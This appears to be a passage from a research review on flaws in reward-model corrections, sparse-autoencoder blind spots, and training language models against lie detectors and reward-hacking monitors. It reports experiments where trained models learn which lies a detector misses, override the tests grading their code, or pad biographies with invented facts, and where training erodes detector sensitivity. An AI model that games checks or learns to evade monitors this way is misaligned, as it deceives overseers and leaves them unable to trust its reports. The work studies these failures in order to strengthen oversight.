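The proof constructs four situations that look identical on the test set but have different outcomes. Suppose an answer has three features, which can be thought of as length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality alone, while the proxy is the sum of all three. In the audit set the features are independent, so the correction subtracts length and leaves confidence plus quality. The four situations differ only in the reference model, from which training starts. In its answers, length has correlation $\rho_{LC}$ with confidence and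 $\rho_{LQ}$ with quality.

With normally distributed features, rewarding length also raises whatever accompanies length in the reference model's answers. Removing the reward for length takes that rise away, so the correction changes the two averages by

$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\rho_{LC}}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}} = -\frac{\rho_{LQ}}{\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. The table gives the four cases for $\beta = 1$.

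| $\rho_{LC}$ | $\rho_{LQ}$ | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The third case counts as substitution even though confidence falls, because the definition covers any change in another spurious feature, up or down. The label therefore does not by itself mean that a second flaw got worse. If $\rho_{LC}$ had the opposite sign, confidence would rise and the proof would still hold.

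Tests that only rank answers also miss changes in the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves the rankings unchanged but alters the policy, because the KL penalty counts for more or less relative to the reward. In the invented example of padded answers, dividing all the rewards by four at $\beta = 0.5$ would have the same effect as raising $\beta$ to 2, which cut padding from 86% to 22%. Subtracting a feature usually changes the scale too, so Lamparth and colleagues ask developers to report the spread of scores before and after a correction.

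The theorem rules out a guarantee, but fixed tests can still be informative. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wen and other researchers trained ten reward models of varying accuracy and optimised policies against them. The rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and the policies' results was 0.61 after reinforcement learning, and 0.75 when the reward model only picked the best of several answers. The proof also depends on the audit answers coming from somewhere other than the reference model. If testers use the reference model's answers and know $\beta$, they can reweight them to estimate what the trained policy would do. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the reference model rarely gives.

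### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

To see whether substitution happens in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, against a leading open reward model. They subtracted a penalty for length, so that the reward became

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n(y)}{100},$$

where $n(y)$ is the number of tokens in the answer. They used three strengths, $\lambda = 0$, 4 and 8, and ran the training four times at each. Afterwards they tested the policies on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark and 1,000 open-ended trivia questions, for which the model also had to state how confident it was.

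| Measure | Before training | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Open-ended accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The AUC here measures how well stated confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage. At $\lambda = 4$ the changes were close to the limit of what four runs can establish. At $\lambda = 8$ they were statistically significant, though the size of the accuracy loss is uncertain (the 95% confidence interval for final accuracy is 29% to 52%).

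Lamparth and colleagues attribute the result to hedging. Reward models often score a hedged answer below a confident one, and hedging also adds words, so a length penalty further favours answers without hedges. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test whether the reward for confidence drove the change. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points between $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 8$, and 15 of those points came from the fall in accuracy. The evidence that the penalty did harm is therefore stronger than the evidence that it redirected training pressure towards confidence. The experiment also used only one policy model, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

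The length penalty had no clear effect on flattery, which the researchers measured by how often the model abandoned a correct answer when the user questioned it. They had some reason to expect an effect. Eight models gave 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and the answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could favour such answers in another setting.

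In an earlier experiment that Lamparth and colleagues cite, Miao and other researchers applied the same kind of penalty to three other language models. Answer quality still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was excessive refusal. They did not measure whether the models refused more often with the penalty than without it, so the problem may have existed without the penalty.

### Biases that survive correction

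Developers have been correcting reward models for length for several years, and some of the corrections have gone too far. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the one at the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Each school mathematics problem in the test had a short correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length and a correct answer more than twice as long. A reward model with no length bias should choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is short or long.

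None of the five did. An older model chose the correct answer much more often when it was long. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, chose the correct answer less often when it was long, so they could pick a short wrong answer over a long correct one.

A bias toward confident answers had persisted too. All five models scored wrong answers higher when they were stated directly than when they included a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure". When the researchers added such a phrase to correct answers, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. They also found that scores depended on an answer's position among the options and on how closely its text resembled the style of particular language models, two biases that earlier work had not described.

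Fein and colleagues tried to remove these biases from inside the reward model. For length, they average the model's final-layer activations over long answers and over short ones, and take the difference between the two averages as a direction $p$ of length one. They then remove that direction from each activation $h$ before the model computes a score:

$$h' = h - (p^{\top}h)\,p.$$

This greatly reduced length, uncertainty and position biases without a significant loss of accuracy on RewardBench 2. It worked poorly for flattery and model style, which don't seem to lie along a single direction. Fein and colleagues suggest that these biases are more entangled with real signs of quality and with one another, which would also make substitution more likely when developers try to correct them.

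Lamparth and colleagues compared this method with a published correction by Huang and other researchers, which fits a curve of reward against length and subtracts it. A small language model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each of the five reward models picked the best one. Across all prompts and answers, the curve method cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But picking the best answer only involves comparing answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and its sign reversed for three reward models.

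The chosen answers reflected this. With the curve method, their general quality fell slightly for two reward models, rose slightly for two and did not clearly change for the fifth. In one case, accuracy on mathematics problems dropped from 71.5% to 67.9%. The method of Fein and colleagues improved general answer quality for four of the five reward models and reduced it for the other. However, three researchers worked on both papers, and they used the curve method with a single untuned setting. Huang's team had reported win-rate gains of roughly 7 to 9.5 percentage points for policies trained on its corrected rewards.

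### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on correcting preference-based training. In five of them, some measure of true reward fell in at least one setting, although for the methods of Huang and Fein this evidence comes from the new comparison, not the original papers. Another twelve showed that the trained policy improved but did not measure the other spurious features that might have changed. The remaining thirteen, including the patterning method of Wang, Donoway and Murfet, did not isolate the correction's effect on a policy's true reward.

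None of the 30 works therefore provided enough evidence to certify a successful mitigation as Lamparth and colleagues define it. This gap in measurement does not show that the corrections failed. A contaminated success may be good enough for a developer if the second flaw is mild and known. But corrections happen in rounds, and if nobody measures what else the first one changed, any flaw it introduced carries into the next round without the developers knowing.

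The proposed remedy is to test a correction on the outputs of the policy it produces. Developers would train a policy briefly on the corrected reward, or use that reward to pick the best of many answers, and compare the results with those from the original reward. They would measure true reward as well as they can and track at least length, confidence and flattery. They should repeat the test with two different reference models, because the theorem shows that the same correction can succeed with one and fail with another.

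According to a second theorem, this comparison is enough to identify the outcome. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since the outcomes are defined by the quantities developers would now be measuring. The practical difficulty is measuring true reward. In the length experiment, a team that relied on multiple-choice questions would have seen no harm, although open-ended questions revealed a large loss. The list of features is also never complete, so a team can claim only that it found no substitution among the features it measured.

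### How sparsity creates blind spots

A language model represents far more concepts than it has units in a layer, so each unit takes part in many concepts and is hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network trained to rewrite the model's activations as a combination of a few entries, called latents, from a large dictionary. Ideally, each latent responds to one recognisable concept, so researchers could use it as a detector for that concept.

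If $a$ is the model's activation, the autoencoder computes a list of latent values $f$ and then a reconstruction $\hat a$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and constants $b$ to minimise

$$\lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i| .$$

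The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds a penalty when latents are active, or "fire", and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that penalty. Some versions replace the second term with a fixed limit on the number of active latents. Sparsity is a proxy for whether a person can understand the latents, which nothing in the formula measures. The proxy fails when one concept implies another.

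Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) use the word "short", which starts with S, as an example in *A is for Absorption*. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and the word "short" by perpendicular unit vectors $u$ and $v$, respectively. The activation is $u$ for "sun" and $u + v$ for "short". The readable solution has a general latent for $u$ and a specific latent for $v$. On "short", both fire with value 1, the reconstruction is perfect and the sparsity penalty is $2\lambda$.

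The autoencoder can do better by pointing the specific latent along $u + v$. This direction has length $\sqrt 2$, so when it is rescaled to length one, the latent has to fire with value $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$. The reconstruction is still perfect, but the penalty falls to $1.41\lambda$ because the general latent no longer needs to fire on "short". The general latent now computes $u^{\top}a - v^{\top}a$, which is 1 for "sun" and 0 for "short". Anyone who looks at a sample of its activations will see a detector for words starting with S, and may not notice that it misses "short".

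Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed part of the general feature. They first produced it in an artificial setting with four features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When they made one feature occur only alongside another, the general latent stopped firing when both were present, and the two unrelated features were unaffected.

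They then found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 2B. One latent in a published autoencoder looked like a detector for words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Removing this latent sharply reduced the model's ability to name the word's first letter, but removing it had no significant effect if the researchers first stripped out its component along the "starts with S" direction. The model was therefore using first-letter information that the autoencoder had placed in the "short" latent.

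Absorption is convenient to study in spelling because the right answers are known, but it could matter more elsewhere. Chanin and colleagues point to latents for bias or deception, where a detector with unexplained gaps would give false reassurance. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a latent for numerical quantities that stops firing on dates and percentages once those have their own latents.

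### A detector for absorption

One response is to keep the autoencoder and measure how much absorption it has. Chanin and colleagues train an ordinary probe to recognise each first letter from the model's activations. They identify the latents that seem to represent the letter, and collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of those latents fires. For each such word, they measure how much every active latent contributes to the model's naming of the letter. A word counts as absorbed if one latent has a much larger effect than any other and points at least slightly in the probe's direction. The absorption rate is

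$$\frac{\text{number of absorbed words}}{\text{number of words the probe classifies correctly}}.$$

*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) illustrates the idea with ten cases of an S-word. If other latents have taken over three, the rate is 30%.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones. Larger dictionaries and greater sparsity made it worse, and adjusting them did not eliminate it. They regard their figures as underestimates, because the measure misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or where the general latent fires weakly. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, by which point the model has copied the letter information to a later position in the text.

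*SAEBench* (2025), a set of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders, extends the measure to partial and shared absorption. It replaces the test of each latent's effect on the model's output with a direct calculation of how much the latent contributes to the probe's direction (*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, 2025). This allows comparisons across all layers.

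Researchers can use these measures to judge how far to trust an autoencoder, but the measures don't fill the gaps. They also work only for concepts that already have a good probe, and then the probe may be the better detector. No latent in the published Gemma autoencoders matched the probes at recognising first letters. Chanin and colleagues suggest a method that might not need labels. Absorption leaves a mismatch between the direction a latent responds to and the direction it adds to the reconstruction, so researchers might search for that mismatch, though it could have other causes.

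### A new objective and a new error

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the objective instead. Their method, named after Russian nesting dolls, divides the dictionary into nested parts and requires each part to reconstruct the activation without help from the latents outside it. With part sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$, training minimises

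$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \lVert a - \hat a_{m_j} \rVert^2 \quad \text{plus the sparsity terms},$$

where $\hat a_{m_j}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m_j$ latents alone. The smallest part has to cope with every input using few latents, so it tends to learn general concepts, and the later parts add detail.

In the two-feature example, let the smallest part contain only the general latent. If that latent doesn't fire on "short", the smallest part reconstructs nothing and its error is $\lVert u + v \rVert^2 = 2$. If the latent fires with value 1, the error is only 1. When the penalty applies to both parts, the totals for "short" are

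$$\text{absorbing: } 2 + 1.41\lambda, \qquad\qquad \text{readable: } 1 + 3\lambda .$$

At $\lambda = 0.1$ these come to 2.14 and 1.3, so absorption is no longer advantageous. It would be advantageous again only if $\lambda$ were above about 0.63.

Bussmann and colleagues trained such autoencoders, with 65,536 latents in five nested parts, on Gemma 2 2B and compared them with standard autoencoders of the same size. The table shows the results with an average of 40 active latents per token.

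| Measure | Standard (BatchTopK) | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance of activations explained | 72% | 70% |

The new objective removed about nine-tenths of the measured absorption, but reconstruction was slightly worse and training took about 50% longer. It also did better on tests unrelated to spelling, such as removing one concept from a classifier without disturbing the others. As the dictionary grew, standard autoencoders often got worse at such tasks, while Matryoshka autoencoders held steady or improved on almost all measures.

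Two months later, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Feature Hedging* that the method increases a different error, which they call hedging. When an autoencoder has too few latents to represent two correlated features separately, it mixes some of the second feature into the latent for the first. The reconstruction error causes this, even with no sparsity penalty.

An example with the same two directions shows why. Let $u$ occur in a quarter of all inputs, and let $v$ accompany it in a fifth of those cases. With a single latent along $u$, the autoencoder reconstructs $u$ perfectly but misses $v$ in 5% of inputs, so the average squared error is 0.05. Tilting the latent towards $v$ adds a small error when $u$ occurs alone but reduces the error when both occur. Without a penalty or constant terms, the best tilt includes about a quarter as much of $v$ as of $u$ and lowers the average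 error to about 0.038. In the artificial experiment with these frequencies, the trained latent contained $v$ and $u$ in about the same proportion.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity penalty | Reconstruction error |
| Features involved | One implies the other | Any correlated pair |
| Effect on a latent | Fails to fire in some cases | Mixes in part of another feature |
| Gets worse with | A larger dictionary | A smaller dictionary |

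Chanin and colleagues measure hedging in real autoencoders by adding 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continuing training. If an old latent had also been representing a feature that had no latent of its own, its direction should shift once that feature gets one. They measure the shift along the new latents and subtract the shift expected along random directions. On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much more severe in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer than in larger ones, but it was still present at 65,536.

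The inner parts of a Matryoshka autoencoder are small dictionaries. The smallest that Bussmann and colleagues used had 2,048 latents, well within the range where hedging is severe. Chanin and colleagues conclude that the method reduces absorption but increases hedging. The absorption rate measures the improvement but not the new error, just as a length test can show that a length correction worked without detecting the errors it introduced. The gains on other tasks suggest that the method was worthwhile overall, but it might not be for a team that wants an uncontaminated latent for one concept.

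Chanin and colleagues propose giving each nested part its own weight in the objective. More weight on the inner parts reduces absorption but increases hedging. Adjusting the weights produced cleaner latents than the original equal weighting, but absorption and hedging both remained.

A follow-up, *HiPACE* (2026), suggests that the nested objective may also discard detail sooner. Suppose a specific latent removes a reconstruction error of $\alpha^2$ and every active latent costs $\lambda$. If the general latent is already active, the specific one is worth using only when $\lambda < \alpha^2$. In a standard autoencoder the threshold is higher, at

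$$\lambda < \alpha^2\,\frac{k}{k-1},$$

where $k$ is the number of specific features active together. With two of them, a standard autoencoder would tolerate twice the cost before it dropped them, because its specific latents also carry part of the general feature. The argument assumes that the smallest part of the dictionary has learned the general feature exactly. Hedging makes that doubtful, since a small dictionary tends to learn a mixture.

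## Does training on a detector remove a failure or hide it?

A corrected objective can move a failure into a feature that nobody measures. Training on a detector carries the further risk that the failure will persist but no longer trigger the detector. The dispute over whether developers should train on detectors has rested largely on intuition. Two controlled experiments examined the question in settings where researchers could check the results without the detector.

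### A lie detector that guides the labels

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied a way to save on expert annotators. Suppose cheap annotators prefer lies they don't recognise, while expensive experts catch every lie. Developers could ask the experts to label a small sample of answers, train a probe on that sample to recognise lies, and run the probe on the remaining answers. The experts would then review only the flagged answers, and the cheap annotators would judge the rest.

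The dataset for the experiment contains about 65,000 examples. Each has background facts, a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive answer that contradicts the facts. In one example, a company's log records that its app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer reports the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

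Cundy and Gleave simulated the annotators with fixed rewards. An undetected lie earns 2 points, a truthful answer earns 1 and a detected lie earns −1. The usual preference formula turns these rewards into choices, so an undetected lie beats the truth 73% of the time and a detected lie beats it about 12% of the time. (The paper gives 5% for the second figure, but the formula yields 12%.)

Under this scheme the best possible policy still lies, as long as it tells only lies that the detector misses. The incentive disappears if the policy can't tell which lies those are. With a true positive rate of $t$, a lie then earns on average

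$$-1 \times t + 2 \times (1-t) = 2 - 3t,$$

which is less than the 1 point for the truth whenever $t$ is above one third. Even a mediocre detector would be enough to make honesty pay, provided that its mistakes were unpredictable.

### When the model became honest

Cundy and Gleave trained Llama 3.1 8B on the labels with two algorithms. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model writes eight answers to each prompt, a reward model trained on the labels scores them, and training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. In DPO (direct preference optimisation), the model learns directly from the labelled pairs without writing answers during training. GPT-4o, which agreed with human labels 91% of the time, then judged whether the trained models' answers were deceptive. The table shows three of the trained models.

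| Algorithm | Detector's true positive rate | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the outcome changed abruptly with the detector's catch rate. Over 85% of the trained model's answers were deceptive when the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, but the model was mostly honest when the detector caught more than 90%. By the formula above, a lie told at random against the 57% detector would have earned only 0.29 points, so the model must have learned which lies would pass.

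With DPO, under 25% of answers were deceptive at realistic true positive rates, and the share rose gradually as the detector got worse. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference from GRPO to exploration, since only a GRPO model tries several of its own answers to each question. But the original Llama model already answered 22% of the questions deceptively, typically where the prompt pushed it to lie or the lie was harmless. DPO therefore mainly avoided making the model worse, while GRPO with a good detector made it more honest.

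A small change in the detector's threshold could decide whether the trained model is deceptive. The detector caught about 68% of lies at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and about 91% at 1%. A team that chose the lower rate to spare its experts some needless reviews could end up with a deceptive model.

The KL penalty mattered most when the detector was weak. With a true positive rate of about 70% and $\beta$ below 0.05, around 90% of answers were undetected lies. As the researchers raised $\beta$, deception fell towards zero, because the reference model was fairly honest. With a true positive rate of about 90%, the size of the penalty made much less difference. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* describes a method with no detector for the model to learn to evade. It uses a narrower penalty that compares the trained model with the reference model only on the words of the prompt,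 not on the answers. This kept hacking below 3% on three tasks where ordinary training produced rates of up to 100%, with equal or better accuracy.

When Cundy and Gleave trained a reward model directly on the true reward values instead of on noisy choices, the detector's true positive rate had to be about 15 percentage points higher before the policy became honest. They expected this, because a more accurate reward model is better at learning which lies the detector misses. That accuracy is harmful here because the labels reward undetected lies.

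Some of the lies were still detectable after training. In the GRPO model trained against the 57% detector, most deceptive answers scored just low enough to pass, but many still scored well above truthful ones. A lower threshold would have caught them but also flagged more truthful answers. This detector had an advantage because it read the activations of the original model, which training could not alter. A detector that reads the model being trained can also lose accuracy because the model's internal state changes.

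Cundy and Gleave also tried skipping the expert review and treating every flag as correct. With 60,000 deceptive and 60,000 truthful answers, a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, this would save 48,600 reviews. The results were similar until the true positive rate passed 90%, when deception rose again in some runs. The detector may have flagged many truthful answers at that point, and these mistakes may have given the reward model more information about the detector. Expert review keeps that information out of the labels, though the finding is preliminary.

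The dataset has no measure of how useful an answer is, so the model could not raise its reward by doing better honest work. Nanda's argument suggests that penalties are most dangerous in that situation.

### Three environments with a known loophole

Wong and colleagues used tasks in which a model could get more reward by doing better work honestly. They trained Qwen3-4B in three environments whose rewards had a known loophole, without prompting the model to exploit it. They ran every experiment ten times, each time with the training data in a different order, because the same setup can produce reward hacking in one run and not in another.

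The coding environment lets the model override the tests that grade its program. In the medical environment, the model earns a full point for agreeing with a physician's answer and half a point for a wrong answer that matches the patient's mistaken suggestion. In the third environment, the model writes short biographies and earns reward for accuracy, quality and detail, with double weight on detail. It can earn more by inventing facts, although true facts would earn more still.

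Wong and colleagues also trained the model with each loophole closed. For the biographies, they changed the objective by reducing the weight on detail from two to one. The experiment therefore compares both responses to the same flaw.

The first detectors were a probe trained on material from outside the environment and an LLM judge, Qwen3 235B. The judge's instructions explained how the grading worked but did not mention the loophole. In the coding environment, all ten runs without a detector ended in reward hacking. When the researchers added a penalty based on either detector, most runs still did. Models trained with the judge ended up slightly better at solving problems than before training, and those trained with the probe ended up slightly worse. Both did worse than models trained with the loophole closed.

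Even perfect labels did not make screening reliable. In one experiment, Wong and colleagues screened out every hack using their own record of which answers were hacks, but four of the ten runs still ended in hacking. They defined a hack as an answer that overrides the tests and fails to solve the problem. Answers that overrode the tests but also solved the problem stayed in training and earned full reward, so the model kept learning to override tests. Screening removes hacks from training but does not discourage them, so rewarding closely related behaviour can bring them back.

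### Why accuracy beforehand was a poor guide

Before training, two judges were almost equally accurate on a set of coding answers, with Qwen3 235B at 85.7% and GLM 5.1 at 85.2%, but using them to penalize hacking during training led to different results. The model being trained solved 12.7% of test problems with penalties from Qwen3 235B and 19.4% with penalties from GLM 5.1, and fewer of the GLM 5.1 runs ended in hacking.

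Testing a detector on a fixed set of answers shows how many mistakes it makes, but not whether the mistakes follow a pattern. If the detector regularly misses a certain kind of hack, that hack gets full reward each time and becomes more common during training, so the detector's accuracy falls. In three runs with penalties from Qwen3 235B, the judge's accuracy dropped by 43%.

To separate a detector's accuracy from the predictability of its mistakes, Wong and colleagues simulated detectors by randomly reversing some of the true labels. The model could not learn to exploit these mistakes because they had no pattern. Simulated detectors that were right 90% or 70% of the time did at least as well as real detectors of the same or higher accuracy, both at stopping hacking and at preserving what the model learned.

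For random mistakes, the earlier calculation with a 90% accurate detector extends to any accuracy. In the coding environment, a hack earns 3.5 points and an honest attempt earns 0.5, plus 3 more if it succeeds. Let $s$ be the chance of success, $a$ the detector's accuracy on both hacks and honest attempts, and $\lambda$ the deduction for a flag. Honest work has the higher expected reward when

$$0.5 + 3s - \lambda(1-a) \;>\; 3.5 - \lambda a, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \lambda\,(2a-1) \;>\; 3\,(1-s).$$

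The left-hand side is how much more the detector deducts from a hack than from an honest attempt, and the right-hand side is the advantage of hacking without a detector. With a 3-point deduction and a 35% chance that an honest attempt succeeds, the detector has to be right more than 82.5% of the time. If the chance is 50%, it only has to be right more than 75% of the time. Doubling the deduction while keeping the chance at 35% lowers the required accuracy to about 66%. At 50% accuracy, the left-hand side is zero, so increasing the deduction doesn't help.

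The formula suggests that easier problems should reduce hacking, and Wong and colleagues found that they did. They compared training sets on which the model initially solved 20%, 38% and 49% of problems. Without a detector, all runs on the hardest set ended in hacking, compared with 60% on the easiest, where hacking also began about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the training length on the easiest set barely changed the results, so the easier problems had not merely postponed the hacking.

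The formula does not apply to a real detector for long, because $a$ changes as the model learns. Training can also lower the accuracy of detectors that had no part in it. Wong and colleagues showed answers from the Qwen3 235B runs to three other judges, whose accuracy had fallen by 30% to 34%. The estimates are imprecise, but a held-out judge that shares the training judge's weaknesses is clearly a poor check. The researchers suggest that stronger judges, or judges with better instructions, might have kept their accuracy.

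Wong and colleagues trained a probe on hacked answers from three earlier runs in the coding environment. When they repeated those runs with the probe as a penalty, hacking did not emerge and the probe stayed equally sensitive. When they changed the order of the data, the penalty still suppressed hacking, but the probe became less sensitive as the model changed. The second result is more relevant because repeating a run with the same data is seldom practical for a large model.

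In a run with a different probe, no hacking appeared, but the share of known hacks that the probe caught fell from 89% to 48%. The probe had begun with a low threshold and flagged about 60% of the model's answers, all of them falsely, and the model learned to avoid being flagged. A team that counted only hacks would have called the run a complete success, without noticing that its detector would now miss about half of any later hacks. Developers therefore have to measure both how often the model hacks and how well the detector still catches hacks.

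### How strong the signal should be

A penalty has to be large enough to outweigh the gain from hacking, but if it becomes the main part of the reward, the model learns more about avoiding flags than about doing the task. Wong and colleagues varied the size of the penalty, the detector's threshold and how they used its output in training. They compared the results using monitor reward dominance, the relative size of the penalty early in training.

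Runs with higher dominance were much less likely to end in hacking, with a correlation of −0.65. When the penalties were small or the detector seldom raised a flag, the model still hacked despite occasional deductions. Higher dominance also went with a greater loss of sensitivity in the probes, but that correlation was weak, at −0.24, so dominance explains only a small part of the loss. In the strongest setting, a graded penalty had twice the weight of the reward for correct code, and in 40% of those runs the model's answers came to avoid the penalty but were worthless as programs.

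Screening produced the weakest signal. With probes, it did not reduce the detector's sensitivity, though some runs still ended in hacking, through failures the probe had missed from the start. It had no advantage over a penalty when the detector was a judge. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend screening when the detector is a probe, and advise developers to set the threshold low enough to catch most failures, even if the detector also flags many sound answers.

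### Results of the improved designs

Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to the medical and biography environments. They lowered the detectors' thresholds, added easier problems, used the probes for screening, and replaced the judge with a more capable one.

In the medical environment, the improved probe cut the hacking rate by 22.4 percentage points compared with no intervention, and the improved judge cut it by 23.2. Both brought the rate down to the level seen in training with the loophole closed. The probe lowered performance by 1.2 points, while the judge did not affect it. The probe was not a good detector by ordinary standards. It caught only 18% of hacks at a strict threshold, and at the lower one it caught 75% but also flagged 48% of sound answers. So many false alarms would make it useless as an alarm in a released chatbot, but in training a false alarm only wastes a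 sound answer.

The biographies show more clearly what a detector can and can't replace. The table gives average scores between 0 and 1 on test biographies.

| Training | Detail | Correctness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Loophole closed | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| No intervention | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| First judge | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Improved judge | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
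| Improved probe | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.37 |

With no intervention, the model filled its biographies with mostly false details. The improved judge eliminated this, cutting the rate of hacked biographies by 86.2 points, while the improved probe cut it by only 9 points. The probe had caught 68% of hacks in test data, but only about 30% of those that emerged as hacking became common. Easier subjects and screening had helped in the medical environment, but slightly weakened the probe's effect here.

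Closing the loophole still gave the most accurate biographies, with a correctness score of 0.49 compared with 0.32 for the improved judge. The judge stopped the model from gaining by making things up, but the reward still weighted detail twice as heavily as it should have. Wong and colleagues stress that no intervention fully stopped hacking without reducing performance somewhat, although the medical judge came close. They argue that monitoring does not replace careful design of the environment. The comparison supports this view where developers know how to close the loophole. It is weaker evidence about flaws that are hard to correct in the reward, where a detector would be most useful.

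### Rewards for reasoning and rewards for answers

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* (2025) argues that the convention of leaving a model's written reasoning out of the reward helps keep that reasoning informative, since the model isn't penalized for writing down whatever helps it reach a good answer. The reasoning is worth protecting because, according to *CoT Monitoring* (2025), a judge that read the reasoning of OpenAI's most advanced model at the time detected reward hacking much better than one that saw only the model's actions and outputs.

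Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) proposed a framework for predicting when a reward for the reasoning will make it less informative. They divide the total reward into two parts,

$$R = R_{\text{answer}}(y) + R_{\text{reasoning}}(z),$$

where $y$ is the model's answer and $z$ is the reasoning it wrote beforehand. Before training, developers ask how the reasoning that earns the second part relates to the reasoning that helps earn the first.

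The two parts of the reward conflict if scoring well on the answer depends on reasoning that the second part punishes. Suppose a coding model can pass its tests only by overriding them, and a judge deducts points whenever the reasoning mentions this. The model earns the most reward by continuing to override the tests without mentioning it. The parts are independent if the second concerns something irrelevant to the answer, such as whether the reasoning uses British spelling. They are aligned if the same reasoning increases both, as when the model is rewarded for setting out each step of a calculation and doing so also helps it get the sum right.

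Under the framework, conflicting rewards should make reasoning less useful to a monitor, independent rewards should leave it about as useful, and aligned rewards should make it more useful. When Kaufmann and colleagues trained models in environments they had classified in advance, conflicting rewards reduced how much a monitor could learn from the reasoning. They also found that models had difficulty optimising these rewards, so a conflict does not always lead to successful concealment.

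The classification depends on the task as well as the detector. If developers stop the coding model from overriding its tests, thoughts of doing so no longer help it earn reward, and penalizing them no longer conflicts with the reward for the answer. Changing the objective this way makes the detector safer to train on. Kaufmann and colleagues wrote about models' reasoning, but the same argument fits the experiments with answers. Cundy and Gleave's labels gave undetected lies a higher reward than the truth. This conflict was permanent, and only a very accurate detector, limited exploration or a strong KL penalty could contain it. Wong and colleagues reduced the conflict by using easier problems, on which honest work earned reward more often.

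### From small models to large ones

The policies in both detector experiments had between 1 and 8 billion parameters. Cundy and Gleave compared models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and found no clear trend with size. All of them became mostly honest when the detector caught more than 90% of lies. Lies may be easier to detect in larger models. The lie detector's AUC rose from 0.981 on the smallest model to 0.995 on one with 70 billion parameters, although they did not train a policy at that size. But a larger reward model could learn the detector's weaknesses from fewer examples, and Cundy and Gleave don't know which effect would be stronger.

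Some of the conditions that helped may be hard to reproduce at a large company. Cundy and Gleave used a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$ by default, but they note that developers of reasoning models use ever smaller values. Wong and colleagues used 0.001 in their later experiment. The two values aren't directly comparable, because the rewards and training details differ, but the weak restraint may help explain why ordinary penalties failed so often in that experiment. Its judge, Qwen3 235B, also had nearly sixty times as many parameters as the model it was judging, whereas a company training its strongest model has no judge that is much stronger.

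Most evidence about the largest models comes from accidents. OpenAI discovered that some graders used to train its recent models could read the models' reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of training episodes. Anthropic had made a similar mistake, which exposed the reasoning in 8% of episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI found that access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and that its measure of how well a monitor can read the models stayed fairly constant. It also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on that measure.

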